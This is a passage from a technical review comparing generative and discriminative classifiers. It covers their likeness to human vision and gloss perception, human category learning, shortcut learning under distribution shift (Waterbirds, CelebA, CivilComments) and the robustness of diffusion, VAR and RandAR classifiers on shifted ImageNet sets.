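However, a PixelVAE and a ResNet differ in architecture as well as in objective. When Chang Ortega and colleagues trained JEMs on the same pictures, the order reversed, and the purely discriminative JEM matched human gloss ratings better than the purely generative one. JEMs trained on a mixture of the two objectives (α = 0.5) matched the ratings better than both, and better than retrained versions of the PixelVAE and ResNet. These JEMs also contained the most accurate information about lighting and the depth of the bumps. Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that the earlier advantage of generative learning came from differences in architecture.

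The reversal shows that a generative objective alone does not guarantee human-like judgements of gloss, but the PixelVAE's objective may still have mattered to its success. PixelVAEs and JEMs learn p(x) in different ways, and one may suit gloss better. A PixelVAE must pass a summary of the whole picture through a narrow layer and then use it to predict pixels, while a JEM's image term requires no such summary. Chang Ortega and colleagues also compared their networks only with the ratings of the 50 surfaces and did not repeat the misjudgement test, on which the supervised network had failed most clearly.

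More recent evidence suggests that predicting human gloss judgements may not require a model of the scene. In *Human gloss perception reproduced by tiny neural networks*, Morimoto, Akbarinia and colleagues (2026) collected judgements of 3,888 rendered objects from 295 people. People agreed closely with one another, with a median correlation of 0.86 between one person's judgements and the average of the others', but their average judgements correlated only 0.52 with true reflectance. They then trained networks directly on the human judgements. A network with a single 15 × 15 pixel filter, which responds mainly to bright spots and diagonal streaks, reached a correlation of 0.65 with people's judgements. A much deeper network, trained on true reflectance with hundreds of thousands of extra images, correlated about 0.9 with true reflectance but less than 0.5 with people's judgements.

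Unlike the PixelVAE, the tiny networks were trained on human answers. Morimoto and colleagues therefore show how little computation is enough to imitate people's judgements, but not how people arrive at them. Their results also make good agreement with human ratings weaker evidence that a network has inferred the causes of an image, since a single filter can achieve much of that agreement.

### Whether the best weight is always in between

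Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that likeness to humans always peaks between the two objectives. On some benchmarks, the experiment's design makes a poor result at the generative end almost inevitable. A network with α = 1 learns p(x) without any labels. Because p(x) sums over all the labels, swapping the outputs for "cat" and "dog" would leave it unchanged, so this training cannot teach the network which output stands for which animal. The researchers note that the network's classification layer kept its random starting values. Such a network cannot do well on tests that require it to name objects, which include the distorted photographs, the conflicting images and the uncertainty benchmark.

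A generative classifier, by contrast, learns p(x|y) and so uses the labels throughout. The closest equivalent in a JEM is in the middle of the range. The usual way to train a generative classifier is to maximise log p(x,y), since p(x,y) = p(x|y)p(y) and the data fix the label frequencies p(y). Because log p(x,y) is also the sum of log p(x) and log p(y|x), this gives the two terms equal weight. Setting α = 0.5 matches this objective only approximately, because the rescaling changes the balance between the terms, much as Fetaya and colleagues changed it by reweighting the objective of their normalizing flow. But the success of the mixtures could be evidence for generative classifiers as easily as for a compromise between the two objectives.

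Shape bias rose steadily with α, reaching nearly 70% in the best mixtures, compared with 96% for people, so it doesn't clearly peak in the middle either. On shape bias alone, the most human-like network would be the most generative one that can still classify. Yet Chang Ortega and colleagues place the best weight for this benchmark at 0.5 to 0.6, probably because they measured distance from people on accuracy and shape bias together. Recognising fewer objects would then count against a network even as its shape bias improved.

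They also ran the sampler on the conflicting images before classifying them, which shifted each image towards higher probability under the network. This raised shape bias in networks with α of 0.3 or more and had almost no effect at α = 0. They left out the network with α = 1 because its labels were unreliable. The steady rise in shape bias with α is good evidence that the image term increases it, since nothing else about the networks was meant to change. The extra gain from sampling is harder to interpret because the sampler weakened fine texture in the images, and blurring alone can raise a discriminative network's shape bias.

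On error consistency, the mixtures scored higher than both endpoints but lower than Imagen and Stable Diffusion. Chang Ortega and colleagues attribute the gap to the larger models' broader training data and use of captions. If so, the training objective explains only part of the differences between models on this measure.

Chance alone could also keep both endpoints from winning on any of the six benchmarks. Nine of the eleven weights lie between the endpoints, so if all eleven networks were equally good and only noise separated them, a mixture would still come first on all six benchmarks about 30% of the time, or (9/11)⁶. Noise probably does not explain the whole pattern, because the scores changed gradually with α. But most of the networks had only two training runs, which is too few to tell a best weight of 0.5 from one of 0.6.

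The tests of perceptual similarity and gloss are the most informative about the endpoints, because they use a network's internal features and do not require it to name objects. The mixtures beat both endpoints on these tests too, which is the best evidence in the study that each objective adds something the other lacks.

### Fast guesses and slower checks in the brain

Neuroscientists have a similar dispute. Peters and colleagues, who include roughly equal numbers of researchers from each side, argue that the primate brain probably combines both kinds of computation.

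The main evidence for discriminative processing is the speed of human vision. People can extract the gist of an image shown for 50 milliseconds or less, even when another image follows immediately, and can classify some images within 150 to 200 milliseconds. That leaves little time for the brain to form a hypothesis, predict the image it implies and compare that prediction with the actual image. But people take longer over difficult images, which a feedforward network alone does not explain. Discriminative networks with recurrent connections, which feed activity back into the network, currently come closest to human accuracy and reaction times on difficult images.

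The brain could combine the two approaches by making a fast discriminative guess and then refining it. To refine the guess, it would use its current interpretation to predict the sensory input and correct the interpretation where the prediction is wrong. Refining takes time and energy, so it would be most useful when an image is unfamiliar, noisy or partly hidden, or when a mistake would have serious consequences.

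People can often recognise an object draped in cloth, for example, even though none of its own surface is visible. Peters and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ilker Yildirim and others that tested a mixed model on this task. The model simulates how cloth falls over an object, then compares the result with the image using features from a discriminatively trained network instead of pixels. It predicted people's behaviour better than purely generative or purely discriminative models did.

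If this account is right, the model-vs-human benchmark mostly measures the guess, because it deliberately shows images only briefly. With longer viewing, a different weight might be best for a JEM.

Recordings from the brain do not settle the matter, because both sides can explain most of them:

- When one object partly hides another, some neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images, respond as if the hidden edge were visible. This activity tends to arrive slightly late, which suggests that it comes from neighbouring neurons or higher areas. A generative model would fill in the edge from its belief about the object. But a recurrent network trained only to classify might also learn to continue edges, if that helped it recognise things.
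- Imagining something activates the visual cortex, so the visual system can generate images as well as receive them. But people with *aphantasia*, who report no mental images when they try to picture something, see normally. Conscious imagery is therefore not necessary for seeing, though unconscious predictions might be.
- Activity in the visual cortex in complete darkness resembles the average activity that images evoke, and the resemblance grows with visual experience. This is what a generative model would predict if the activity represents the brain's expectations in the absence of evidence. Random noise in a discriminative network also has some structure, but nobody has shown that it would match in this way.

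Peters and colleagues warn that behaviour alone may not reveal which kind of computation a system uses. They recommend comparing internal representations as well, and testing people and models on tasks such as learning a new category from one example. People do better than current discriminative networks at learning unfamiliar objects from a single view.

### Teaching people the same category in two ways

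Experiments can vary how people learn a concept while keeping the examples the same, much as Chang Ortega and colleagues varied the training of a network. In *Category Learning by Inference and Classification*, Yamauchi and Markman (1998) had one group predict an item's category from its features. A second group was told the category and some of the features and predicted a missing feature, and a third group did both tasks. Yamauchi and Markman concluded that the two tasks require different strategies, and that people form categories in a way that suits the task they learned from.

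Hsu and Griffiths (2010), in *Effects of generative and discriminative learning on use of category variability*, point out that predicting a missing feature requires a generative model, whereas a discriminative one is enough to predict the category. They tested the distinction more directly by teaching 24 students to sort vertical lines into the "signs" of two alien tribes. Tribe A's lines were 110 to 150 pixels long, while Tribe B's varied much more, from 300 to 600 pixels.

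Both groups of twelve saw the same lines with the same labels. In the generative condition, an alien from one of the tribes appeared and then produced a sign. In the discriminative condition, the sign appeared first, and a translator then reported which tribe it came from. The students were then tested on lines of intermediate length.

A generative learner should assign more of these lines to tribe B. A 200-pixel line is closer in length to every line in A than to any line in B, but it is 4.9 standard deviations from A's average and only 2.4 from B's. If a learner models each tribe's line lengths as a bell curve, this line is about 1,700 times as probable under B. A discriminative learner only needs a dividing point somewhere between 150 and 300 pixels, and how much each tribe's lines vary matters less.

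As predicted, students in the generative condition assigned intermediate lines to tribe B more often, and the overall difference between the groups was statistically significant. Among the individual lengths, the difference was clear at 216 and 233 pixels.

These experiments suggest that a person's concept of a category depends partly on how they learned it, so there may be no single human standard for a network to match. But Hsu and Griffiths also worded the test differently for the two groups, asking the generative group which alien was more likely to have produced the sign and the discriminative group which tribe the sign belonged to. The wording alone may have prompted the generative group to think about how variable each tribe's signs were, even if both groups had learned the same thing.

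## Training from scratch on data with misleading cues

In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Alexander Li, Ananya Kumar and Deepak Pathak compared generative and discriminative classifiers trained on the same misleading data. They trained every classifier from scratch so that differences in earlier training data could not explain the results. They did not use their knowledge of the spurious features, and they chose each model's settings by its accuracy on ordinary validation data.

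These experiments test whether a classifier relies on the feature that people mean by the label when another feature predicts the label nearly as well. This is a narrower question than whether the classifier is human-like, and the experiments involve no human observers.

### Five datasets

- **Waterbirds.** Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, usually putting waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
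- **CelebA.** The task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair. Of 162,770 training faces, only 1,387 belong to blond men.
- **Camelyon17.** The task is to detect tumour tissue in microscope images. The training images come from three hospitals and the test images from another, which may stain its slides differently.
- **FMoW.** Each satellite image shows one of 62 kinds of building or land use, as *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) explains. The test images come from different years, and the score is the accuracy in the worst region of the world.
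- **CivilComments.** The task is to detect toxic online comments. Mentions of certain groups, such as Muslims or women, correlate with the label.

Average accuracy can hide a failure on a small group. On images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that mislabelled every waterbird on land and nothing else would still be 98.8% accurate. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup a model handles worst.

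Li, Kumar and Pathak compared diffusion classifiers with ResNets on images, and a small language model with a discriminative Transformer on text. In the table, "shifted" means accuracy at the new hospital for Camelyon17 and worst-group accuracy for the other datasets.

| | Standard training, ordinary | Standard training, shifted | Best discriminative method, shifted | Generative, ordinary | Generative, shifted |
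|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.2% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier always did best on the shifted data, but on two datasets a simple change to discriminative training, using equally many examples of each class, worked almost as well. With this change, the discriminative network came within half a point of the generative classifier on CelebA and had higher ordinary accuracy (94.1%). On CivilComments, it was 3.3 points behind on the worst group but 10.3 points ahead on ordinary comments.

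### Effective robustness

A classifier may do better on shifted data only because it is better at the task in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, describe a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second model scores higher on the shifted data, yet it loses far more. To separate the two effects, they define *effective robustness*:

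$$\text{effective robustness} = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ordinary}})$$

Here β is the expected accuracy on shifted data of a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. If standard models with 90% ordinary accuracy usually score 60% on the shifted data, a model with 90% ordinary accuracy that scores 68% on the shifted data has an effective robustness of 8 points. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that only larger and more varied training data improved robustness to several kinds of natural shift.

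Li, Kumar and Pathak found effective robustness on CelebA, CivilComments and two additional photograph datasets, Living-17 and Entity-30, and perhaps on Camelyon17, where the results were noisy. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers lay on the same trend line as the discriminative ones, but higher up. The largest gain in the table, 47 points on Waterbirds, is therefore about what the trend predicts for a classifier with such high ordinary accuracy.

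A model can also gain effective robustness if its accuracy falls on ordinary data but stays the same on shifted data. Taori and colleagues therefore also check whether accuracy on shifted data rises, which it did on both CelebA and CivilComments.

### Gradients that do not vanish

Li, Kumar and Pathak's explanation is that training updates become very small once a network has found the shortcut. In discriminative training, each example raises the logit of its correct label in proportion to 1 minus the label's current probability. That difference is 0.5 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 99%. Once the network can give most waterbird images a 99% probability of the correct label from the background alone, it learns almost nothing more about birds from those images, and it can then memorise the few exceptions.

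In generative training, the model keeps learning from every example, because it can always raise the probability of the input a little further. Li, Kumar and Pathak measured gradients on CivilComments, where their minority group was toxic comments that mention Black people. In the discriminative network, the gradients from majority examples soon vanished, and those from minority examples started high and then decayed. In the generative network, the two groups had similar gradients, which grew slightly during training.

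The images a generative classifier produces also help show what it has learned. As training on CelebA continued, the model gave blond men a higher probability, so it was linking hair colour less closely to gender. It did not need to produce good images to classify well, since its images still had obvious flaws when its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, had already reached 90%.

### Model size

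Model size does not seem to explain the difference. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters and a ResNet-50 only 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds or Camelyon17, and on FMoW only the first increase in size helped. On CivilComments, the discriminative network was larger than the generative one.

Making a network larger can even worsen the results of discriminative training. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) widened a small ResNet on CelebA while giving the rare groups extra weight in training. The error on the worst group rose from 25.6% to more than 60%. They suggest that a small network has to learn a feature that works for every group because it cannot memorise the exceptions, whereas a large one can use the misleading cue and memorise the exceptions.

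### Moving the label from the end to the beginning

On CivilComments, Li, Kumar and Pathak could also keep the architecture fixed. They trained the same kind of language model in three ways:

| What the network learned to predict | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The label after the comment, p(y\|x) | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| The comment, then the label, p(x) and p(y\|x) | 91.7% | 35.4% |
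| The comment after the label, p(x\|y) | 79.8% | 61.4% |

Adding p(x) made no difference here, although it made Chang Ortega and colleagues' networks more human-like. This result also limits the argument about gradients, because whether or not the label comes first, learning to predict a comment's words provides gradients that do not vanish, yet it helped only when the label came first.

The last two rows are similar because, as with the JEMs, learning p(x) and p(y|x) together amounts to learning p(x|y) and how common each label is. They differ in how an imperfect network uses the label. When the label comes last, the network predicts it once, after up to 512 tokens of text, and a shortcut may be enough to get it right. When the label comes first, it can affect the prediction of every word, and the classifier adds up the evidence from all of them. The benefit may therefore depend more on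 tying each part of the input to the label than on modelling the input.

### A Gaussian example worked by hand

Li, Kumar and Pathak also studied artificial data simple enough to analyse exactly. The label y is +1 or −1. The core feature follows a bell curve centred on y with standard deviation σ. The spurious feature equals y for 90% of examples and −y for the rest. Many other features are pure noise.

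The generative classifier is *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), which models each class as a bell curve with its own mean and assumes that both classes have the same spread. When the features are independent within each class, as they are here, LDA gives each one a weight equal to the difference between the class means divided by the variance within a class. With unlimited data and σ = 0.15, the weights are as follows:

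- The core feature has means of +1 and −1 and a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225, so its weight is 2 / 0.0225, or about 88.9.
- The spurious feature has means of +0.8 and −0.8 and a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, so its weight is 1.6 / 0.36, or about 4.4.

The spurious feature's weight is only 0.05 times the core feature's weight. But if σ is 0.6, the core weight falls to 2 / 0.36, or about 5.6, and the ratio rises to 0.8.

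In a misleading example where y is +1 but the spurious feature is −1, LDA answers correctly only when the core feature exceeds the ratio. At σ = 0.15, the ratio is 0.05, which is more than six standard deviations below the core feature's average of 1, so LDA almost never gets these examples wrong. At σ = 0.6, the ratio is 0.8, only a third of a standard deviation below the average, and LDA gets 37% of the misleading examples wrong. A classifier that used only the core feature would get 5% wrong. LDA still has the higher average accuracy across all examples, 96.2% compared with 95.2%, because the spurious feature is usually right.

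Part of this error arises because LDA assumes the spurious feature follows a bell curve, but the feature takes only two values. A generative classifier with the correct distributions and a perfect discriminative classifier would both use a ratio of about 0.4 and get 16% of the misleading examples wrong.

LDA therefore gives more weight to features that vary little within a class, whether or not people mean those features by the label. Dogs differ greatly in breed and pose, so if most of the dog pictures in a dataset came from one website, the site's unchanging watermark could be the more consistent feature. In the Gaussian example with σ = 0.6, when the spurious feature's reliability is raised from 90% to 95%, LDA gives it 1.7 times the core feature's weight and misclassifies 88% of the misleading examples.

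### Why logistic regression takes the shortcut

The discriminative counterpart is logistic regression, which learns a weight for each feature by predicting the label. If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, training moves towards the *max-margin* solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct label.

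Suppose there are 200 training examples, and the spurious feature is misleading in 20 of them. The core feature has a size of 1 and the spurious feature has a size of 5. Each example also has its own noise pattern of length 20, which does not overlap with the others.

- Using only the core feature takes a weight of 1, so the sum of squares is 1.
- Using the spurious feature takes a weight of 0.2, which adds 0.04. The 20 misleading examples then score −1, so each needs another 2 points from its own noise pattern. That takes a weight of 0.1 per example and adds 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. The total is 0.24.

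A classifier that uses the shortcut and memorises the 20 exceptions therefore has much smaller weights than one that uses only the core feature. In LDA, a feature's size doesn't affect its influence. Making the spurious feature five times as large, for example, cuts its weight to a fifth.

In Li, Kumar and Pathak's simulation with σ = 0.15 and 1,024 noise features, LDA and logistic regression had similar accuracy on ordinary data. LDA put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression gave it considerable weight until it was trained on thousands. With σ = 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

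A discriminative classifier can also be made insensitive to size. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) first *whitened* the data, rescaling and recombining the features until all had the same variance and none were correlated. On nearly identical artificial data, logistic regression then relied much less on the spurious feature. They also derived the weights that a max-margin classifier approaches on whitened data when there are many examples and even more noise features, and the ratio of spurious to core weight is the same as LDA's. LDA's advantage in the Gaussian example may therefore come from its adjustment for variance, which a discriminative classifier can share without modelling each class.

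### When discriminative training wins

Li, Kumar and Pathak varied the size of the spurious feature, the amount of noise and the spread of the core feature, using 32 training examples each time. They found three main outcomes:

- With little noise, logistic regression was better on both ordinary and shifted data, since it had little noise to overfit to.
- With a lot of noise, LDA was better on both.
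- With moderate noise and a suitably strong spurious feature, logistic regression was better on ordinary data and LDA on shifted data.

As the core feature became less reliable, LDA relied more on the spurious and noisy features. Li, Kumar and Pathak place Waterbirds and FMoW in the second category, CelebA and CivilComments in the third, and Camelyon17 on the border between them. But they sorted the datasets by which classifier had performed better, because noise and the spread of the core feature are hard to measure in real images. So developers can't yet use the categories to choose a method for a new dataset.

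### Opposite results for text

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, object that LDA has an unfair advantage on Gaussian data because its formula for the weights assumes Gaussian distributions, while logistic regression has to find its weights step by step. They instead compared two small neural networks of nearly equal size, both trained by gradient descent on similar artificial data. The discriminative network had better worst-group accuracy at every amount of training data they tried. With more noise features, the generative network fell almost to chance.

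The generative network may have fitted the data badly. Its accuracy hardly changed when the core feature became more informative, whereas a well-fitted Gaussian model should rely on that feature more in that case. Even so, poor fit is a practical drawback of having to model every feature.

Kasa and colleagues also rewrote film reviews in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English, and paired one style with positive reviews and the other with negative ones. When the pairing held for 90% of the training reviews, a generative GPT-2 scored near zero on the group of reviews it classified least accurately. BERT, a discriminative Transformer, scored about 27% on its worst group, although the two models had similar overall accuracy.

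Their results on CivilComments conflict with Li, Kumar and Pathak's most directly. These are the scores of their largest networks trained from scratch:

| | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, discriminative | 91.9% | 42.2% |
| GPT-2, label last | 92.1% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2, label first (generative) | 90.0% | 36.7% |

This time, the GPT-2 version that put the label first did worse than the other. The studies may differ in how readily their classifiers call a comment toxic. Only about 11% of the comments are toxic, and ignoring such a prior can change the answer, as with the cow and the camel.

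Li, Kumar and Pathak's text classifier ignores how common each label is, so it probably flags many more comments as toxic than a discriminative network. That would lower its ordinary accuracy and raise its accuracy on toxic comments, which fits its scores of 79.8% and 61.4%. Some of its lead on the worst group may therefore come from a lower threshold for toxicity rather than better features.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Kasa and colleagues say their generative classifier also treats the labels as equally common. But they selected their models using a score in which the common class counts most, while Li, Kumar and Pathak used accuracy averaged over the two classes. A fairer comparison would adjust all the classifiers to flag the same share of comments.

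In work outside text, Yang, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) had already reported in *Chroma-VAE* that generative models alone do not prevent shortcut learning. They observed that these models tend to encode shortcuts using very little information, and proposed a method that exploits this tendency.

### Pretrained networks and the Waterbirds gap

Generative training had its largest lead on Waterbirds, by far the smallest dataset. It has 4,795 training images, compared with 76,863 for FMoW and 302,436 for Camelyon17, according to *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022). With so few images, a ResNet trained from scratch on Waterbirds may have learned little about birds.

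Generative training is known to help when data are scarce. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Generative or Discriminative?* that large generative text classifiers did better than discriminative ones with few labelled examples, and that the advantage shrank as the data grew.

Most developers would start from a pretrained network, and the best of these do better on Waterbirds than the generative classifier:

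| | Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds |
|---|---|
| ResNet trained from scratch | 32.2% |
| Pretrained ResNet-50, fine-tuned | 60.0% |
| Small DINOv2 network with logistic regression | 72.7% |
| Generative classifier | 79.4% |
| Pretrained ResNet-50, fine-tuned with group labels | 86.0% |
| Largest DINOv2 network with logistic regression | 92.8% |

Both results for the pretrained ResNet-50 come from Sagawa and colleagues, who introduced the dataset. The higher result required a background label for every training image, so that training could concentrate on the group with the largest error. DINOv2 is a family of networks trained on unlabeled images. In *$A^2$*, Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026) left these networks unchanged and trained only a logistic regression on their outputs, without background labels.

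Pretraining doesn't always make a discriminative classifier as robust as a generative one. When Li, Kumar and Pathak fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on CelebA, it improved but was still less robust than the generative classifier at the same ordinary accuracy.

The generative image classifiers also benefited somewhat from pretraining, because they worked on images compressed by Stable Diffusion's autoencoder. Li, Kumar and Pathak replaced it with a simple compression method fitted to each dataset separately. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 79.4% to 61.7%, still nearly twice the ResNet's, while accuracy on images from Camelyon17's new hospital rose from 90.8% to 93.8%. The autoencoder therefore explains part of the Waterbirds result but not the general pattern.

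Waterbirds also contains labelling errors. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes that three species labelled as waterbirds are really landbirds. This could distort worst-group accuracy, since a classifier that correctly identifies one of these birds as a landbird is marked wrong.

Li, Kumar and Pathak used the same architecture for generative and discriminative classifiers only on text. On images, the architectures differed and only the diffusion models trained on noisy images, so the image results can't separate the effect of learning p(x|y) from the effects of the diffusion network and its noise.

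## Different kinds of generative classifier on the same shifted images

If diffusion classifiers are robust because they learn p(x|y), other generative classifiers should be robust too, even if they were never trained on noisy images. *Your VAR Model Is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (Chen, Inouye and Gao, 2025) compared four kinds of generative classifier with seven discriminative networks on the same photographs, sketches and artworks. All the models were trained on ImageNet.

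### Four ways to model an image

- The diffusion classifier picks the label under which its model removes noise with the least error.
- A *flow-matching model* also learns from noisy images. It treats each one as a point on a straight line between a photograph and pure noise, and it predicts the direction and speed of travel along that line. The classifier picks the label with the smallest prediction error. Chen and colleagues used MeanFlow, a version that can generate an image in very few steps.
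- A *visual autoregressive model* (VAR) converts an image into a series of token grids, from very coarse to fine, and predicts each grid from the label and the coarser grids. Like Parti, it needs only one pass per label.
- The normalizing flow is of the kind that Fetaya and colleagues studied. It turns images into lists of numbers in which each class forms a cluster, and the classifier compares the image's distance from each cluster.

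Chen and colleagues also built an improved VAR classifier. It uses the coarse grids to rule out most labels, which reduces its computation to 1/89 of the diffusion classifier's. That is still more than 1,000 times what a ResNet-50 needs.

### Results on six sets of images

The table gives the percentage of images that each model labelled correctly. "New photos" imitate the original ImageNet photographs, "renditions" include paintings and cartoons, and "odd views" show objects from unusual angles.

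| | ImageNet | New photos | Renditions | Sketches | Odd views | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 90.0 | 81.3 | 40.9 | 46.1 | 30.6 | 5.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 91.9 | 83.4 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 34.7 | 2.0 |
| ViT-L/32 | 91.9 | 83.9 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 30.4 | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.2 | 86.9 | 52.5 | 52.0 | 36.3 | 21.7 |
| Diffusion | 90.3 | 80.6 | 38.3 | 53.7 | 29.4 | 16.2 |
| VAR | 83.3 | 71.9 | 30.6 | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.3 |
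| Improved VAR | 89.3 | 79.3 | 33.1 | 34.0 | 24.5 | 10.0 |
| Normalizing flow | 51.1 | 40.9 | 13.2 | 14.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Flow matching | 50.3 | 44.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 10.3 | 4.8 |

A discriminative network has the highest score in every column. ResNet-34 is the fairest comparison for the diffusion classifier because the two are almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The diffusion classifier beats ResNet-34 by nearly eight points on sketches but does slightly worse on new photographs, renditions and odd views. Its lead on ImageNet-A is larger, but the two vision transformers (ViTs) also beat ResNet-34 there, perhaps because the images in that dataset were chosen to fool a ResNet.

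Each shifted set has only ten images per class, about 1,000 in total, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about three points either way. The diffusion classifier is clearly better than ResNet-50 on sketches, but its score can't be distinguished from those of the two transformers.

### Whether denoising explains the sketches

Neither the VAR nor the normalizing flow did well on sketches. Chen and colleagues infer that the diffusion classifier's robustness on sketches probably comes from learning to remove noise rather than from the generative objective. This would fit the earlier results on the model-vs-human benchmark, where Parti, an autoregressive model, was less accurate than both diffusion models.

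The flow-matching model's result is hard to reconcile with that inference. The model also learned from noisy images, yet it recognised only 3.9% of the sketches, compared with the 1% expected from guessing among 100 classes. Its low overall accuracy doesn't explain this, because the normalizing flow was about as accurate on ordinary photographs and recognised 14.6% of the sketches.

Part of the problem may be how Chen and colleagues scored the flow-matching model. Sudakov, Babenko and Baranchuk (2026), in *Revisiting Autoregressive Models for Generative Image Classification*, tested another flow-matching model, SiT, and found that changing the weights given to different noise levels raised its ImageNet accuracy from 57.6% to 68.5%. But even with better weights, SiT recognised far fewer sketches than a diffusion model of the same size. They also scored MeanFlow in several ways, but it remained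 much less accurate than the diffusion classifier on ordinary photographs.

Earlier work also suggests that denoising is not enough. In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) trained a model to denoise CIFAR-10 images and used its likelihoods to classify them. It was about as accurate as a discriminative network on ordinary images (95.0% against 95.4%) and slightly more accurate on distorted ones (76.2% against 74.4%). But training on noise had mainly helped with noise. When they left out the distortions that add noise, the generative classifier scored 75.7% and the discriminative network 80.2%.

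### An autoregressive model without a fixed order

Sudakov and colleagues also showed that a generative classifier can do well on sketches without learning to remove noise. Most autoregressive models predict an image's tokens in a fixed order, such as row by row. Sudakov and colleagues used RandAR, which learns to predict them in any order. To classify an image, they score it in K random orders under each label y and average the results:

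$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(x \mid \pi_k, y)$$

Here π_k is the k-th order. The table shows the accuracy of their largest models. These scores are lower than those of Chen and colleagues partly because the sketches and ordinary photographs come from all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100.

| | ImageNet | Renditions | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (discriminative use) | 82.7 | 48.6 | 35.4 | 34.5 |
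| Diffusion | 77.2 | 40.2 | 36.7 | 15.3 |
| SiT (flow matching) | 69.7 | 25.7 | 22.3 | 10.4 |
| VAR | 63.0 | 22.2 | 15.3 | 9.0 |
| RandAR, 20 orders | 81.3 | 53.0 | 45.9 | 23.3 |

The comparison is better controlled than Chen and colleagues' because these models are all transformers of similar size that were trained only on ImageNet at the same resolution. RandAR beats the diffusion classifier on every set and is up to 25 times faster.

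Most of RandAR's advantage comes from averaging over many random token orders. A smaller version recognised 28.9% of sketches with a single random order and 40.9% with twenty, while a version with a fixed row-by-row order recognised 30.1%. Averaging likely helps because the label matters most when few tokens are visible. Once most are visible, the model can predict the next one from its neighbours whatever the label is. Across many orders, each region is sometimes predicted early.

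Sudakov and colleagues added slight noise to the compressed images when training their main models, but the noise doesn't explain the result. The smaller version scored 40.6% on sketches when trained with the noise and 40.9% when trained without it.

A broader form of the denoising explanation could still be right. Learning to restore damaged images may be what helps, whether the damage is noise or missing pieces. RandAR predicts tokens from a random selection of the others, which is much like repairing an image with pieces missing. Sudakov and colleagues prove that, on average, its score equals that of a *masked diffusion model*, which learns to fill in hidden tokens.

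They also trained classifiers from scratch on three of the datasets from *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. On tissue images from a new hospital, RandAR reached 76% to 78%, depending on its size. The diffusion classifier reached 53% to 59%, no better than an ordinary discriminative transformer, although a diffusion classifier had scored 90.8% in the earlier study. On the worst group in CelebA, every generative classifier beat every discriminative transformer by at least 11 points. But those transformers may have been weak baselines, since the best ResNet in the earlier study did better than any of these generative classifiers.

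### Strengthening the effect of the label

Chen and colleagues changed how the VAR classifier calculates likelihoods and also fine-tuned it. The improved classifier was six points more accurate than the plain one on ImageNet but two points less accurate on sketches.

The first change, *likelihood smoothing*, addresses unstable tokens. Slightly altering the compressed image changed 69% of its tokens, and therefore the likelihood, even though the decoded image looked almost the same. Smoothing combines the likelihoods of several slightly altered copies.

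The fine-tuning method, *condition contrastive alignment* (CCA), strengthens the influence of the label. It pairs each photograph x with its true label y and a wrong label y′, and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left[\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x|y)}{p_\phi(x|y)}\right]-\lambda\log\sigma\left[-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x|y')}{p_\phi(x|y')}\right]$$

Here p_φ is the original model, p_θ is the model being fine-tuned, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β and λ are constants. The loss falls as p_θ makes the photograph more probable under its true label, and less probable under the wrong one, than p_φ did. CCA adds a discriminative element because it trains the model to separate right labels from wrong ones.

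| | ImageNet | Renditions | Sketches | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain VAR | 83.3 | 30.6 | 36.0 | 10.3 |
| With smoothing | 88.3 | 33.6 | 40.4 | 11.0 |
| With CCA | 88.7 | 34.5 | 34.8 | 9.9 |
| With both | 89.7 | 33.9 | 36.0 | 10.9 |

CCA raised accuracy on ordinary photographs and renditions but lowered it on sketches. Chen and colleagues think CCA makes the model concentrate on features that separate the classes in the training data, which may not carry over to very different images. However, the evidence for the drop on sketches is weak. Without smoothing, the model misclassified about 12 more of the 1,000 sketches when CCA was used, which could easily be chance. With smoothing, it misclassified about 44 more, which is harder to attribute to chance.

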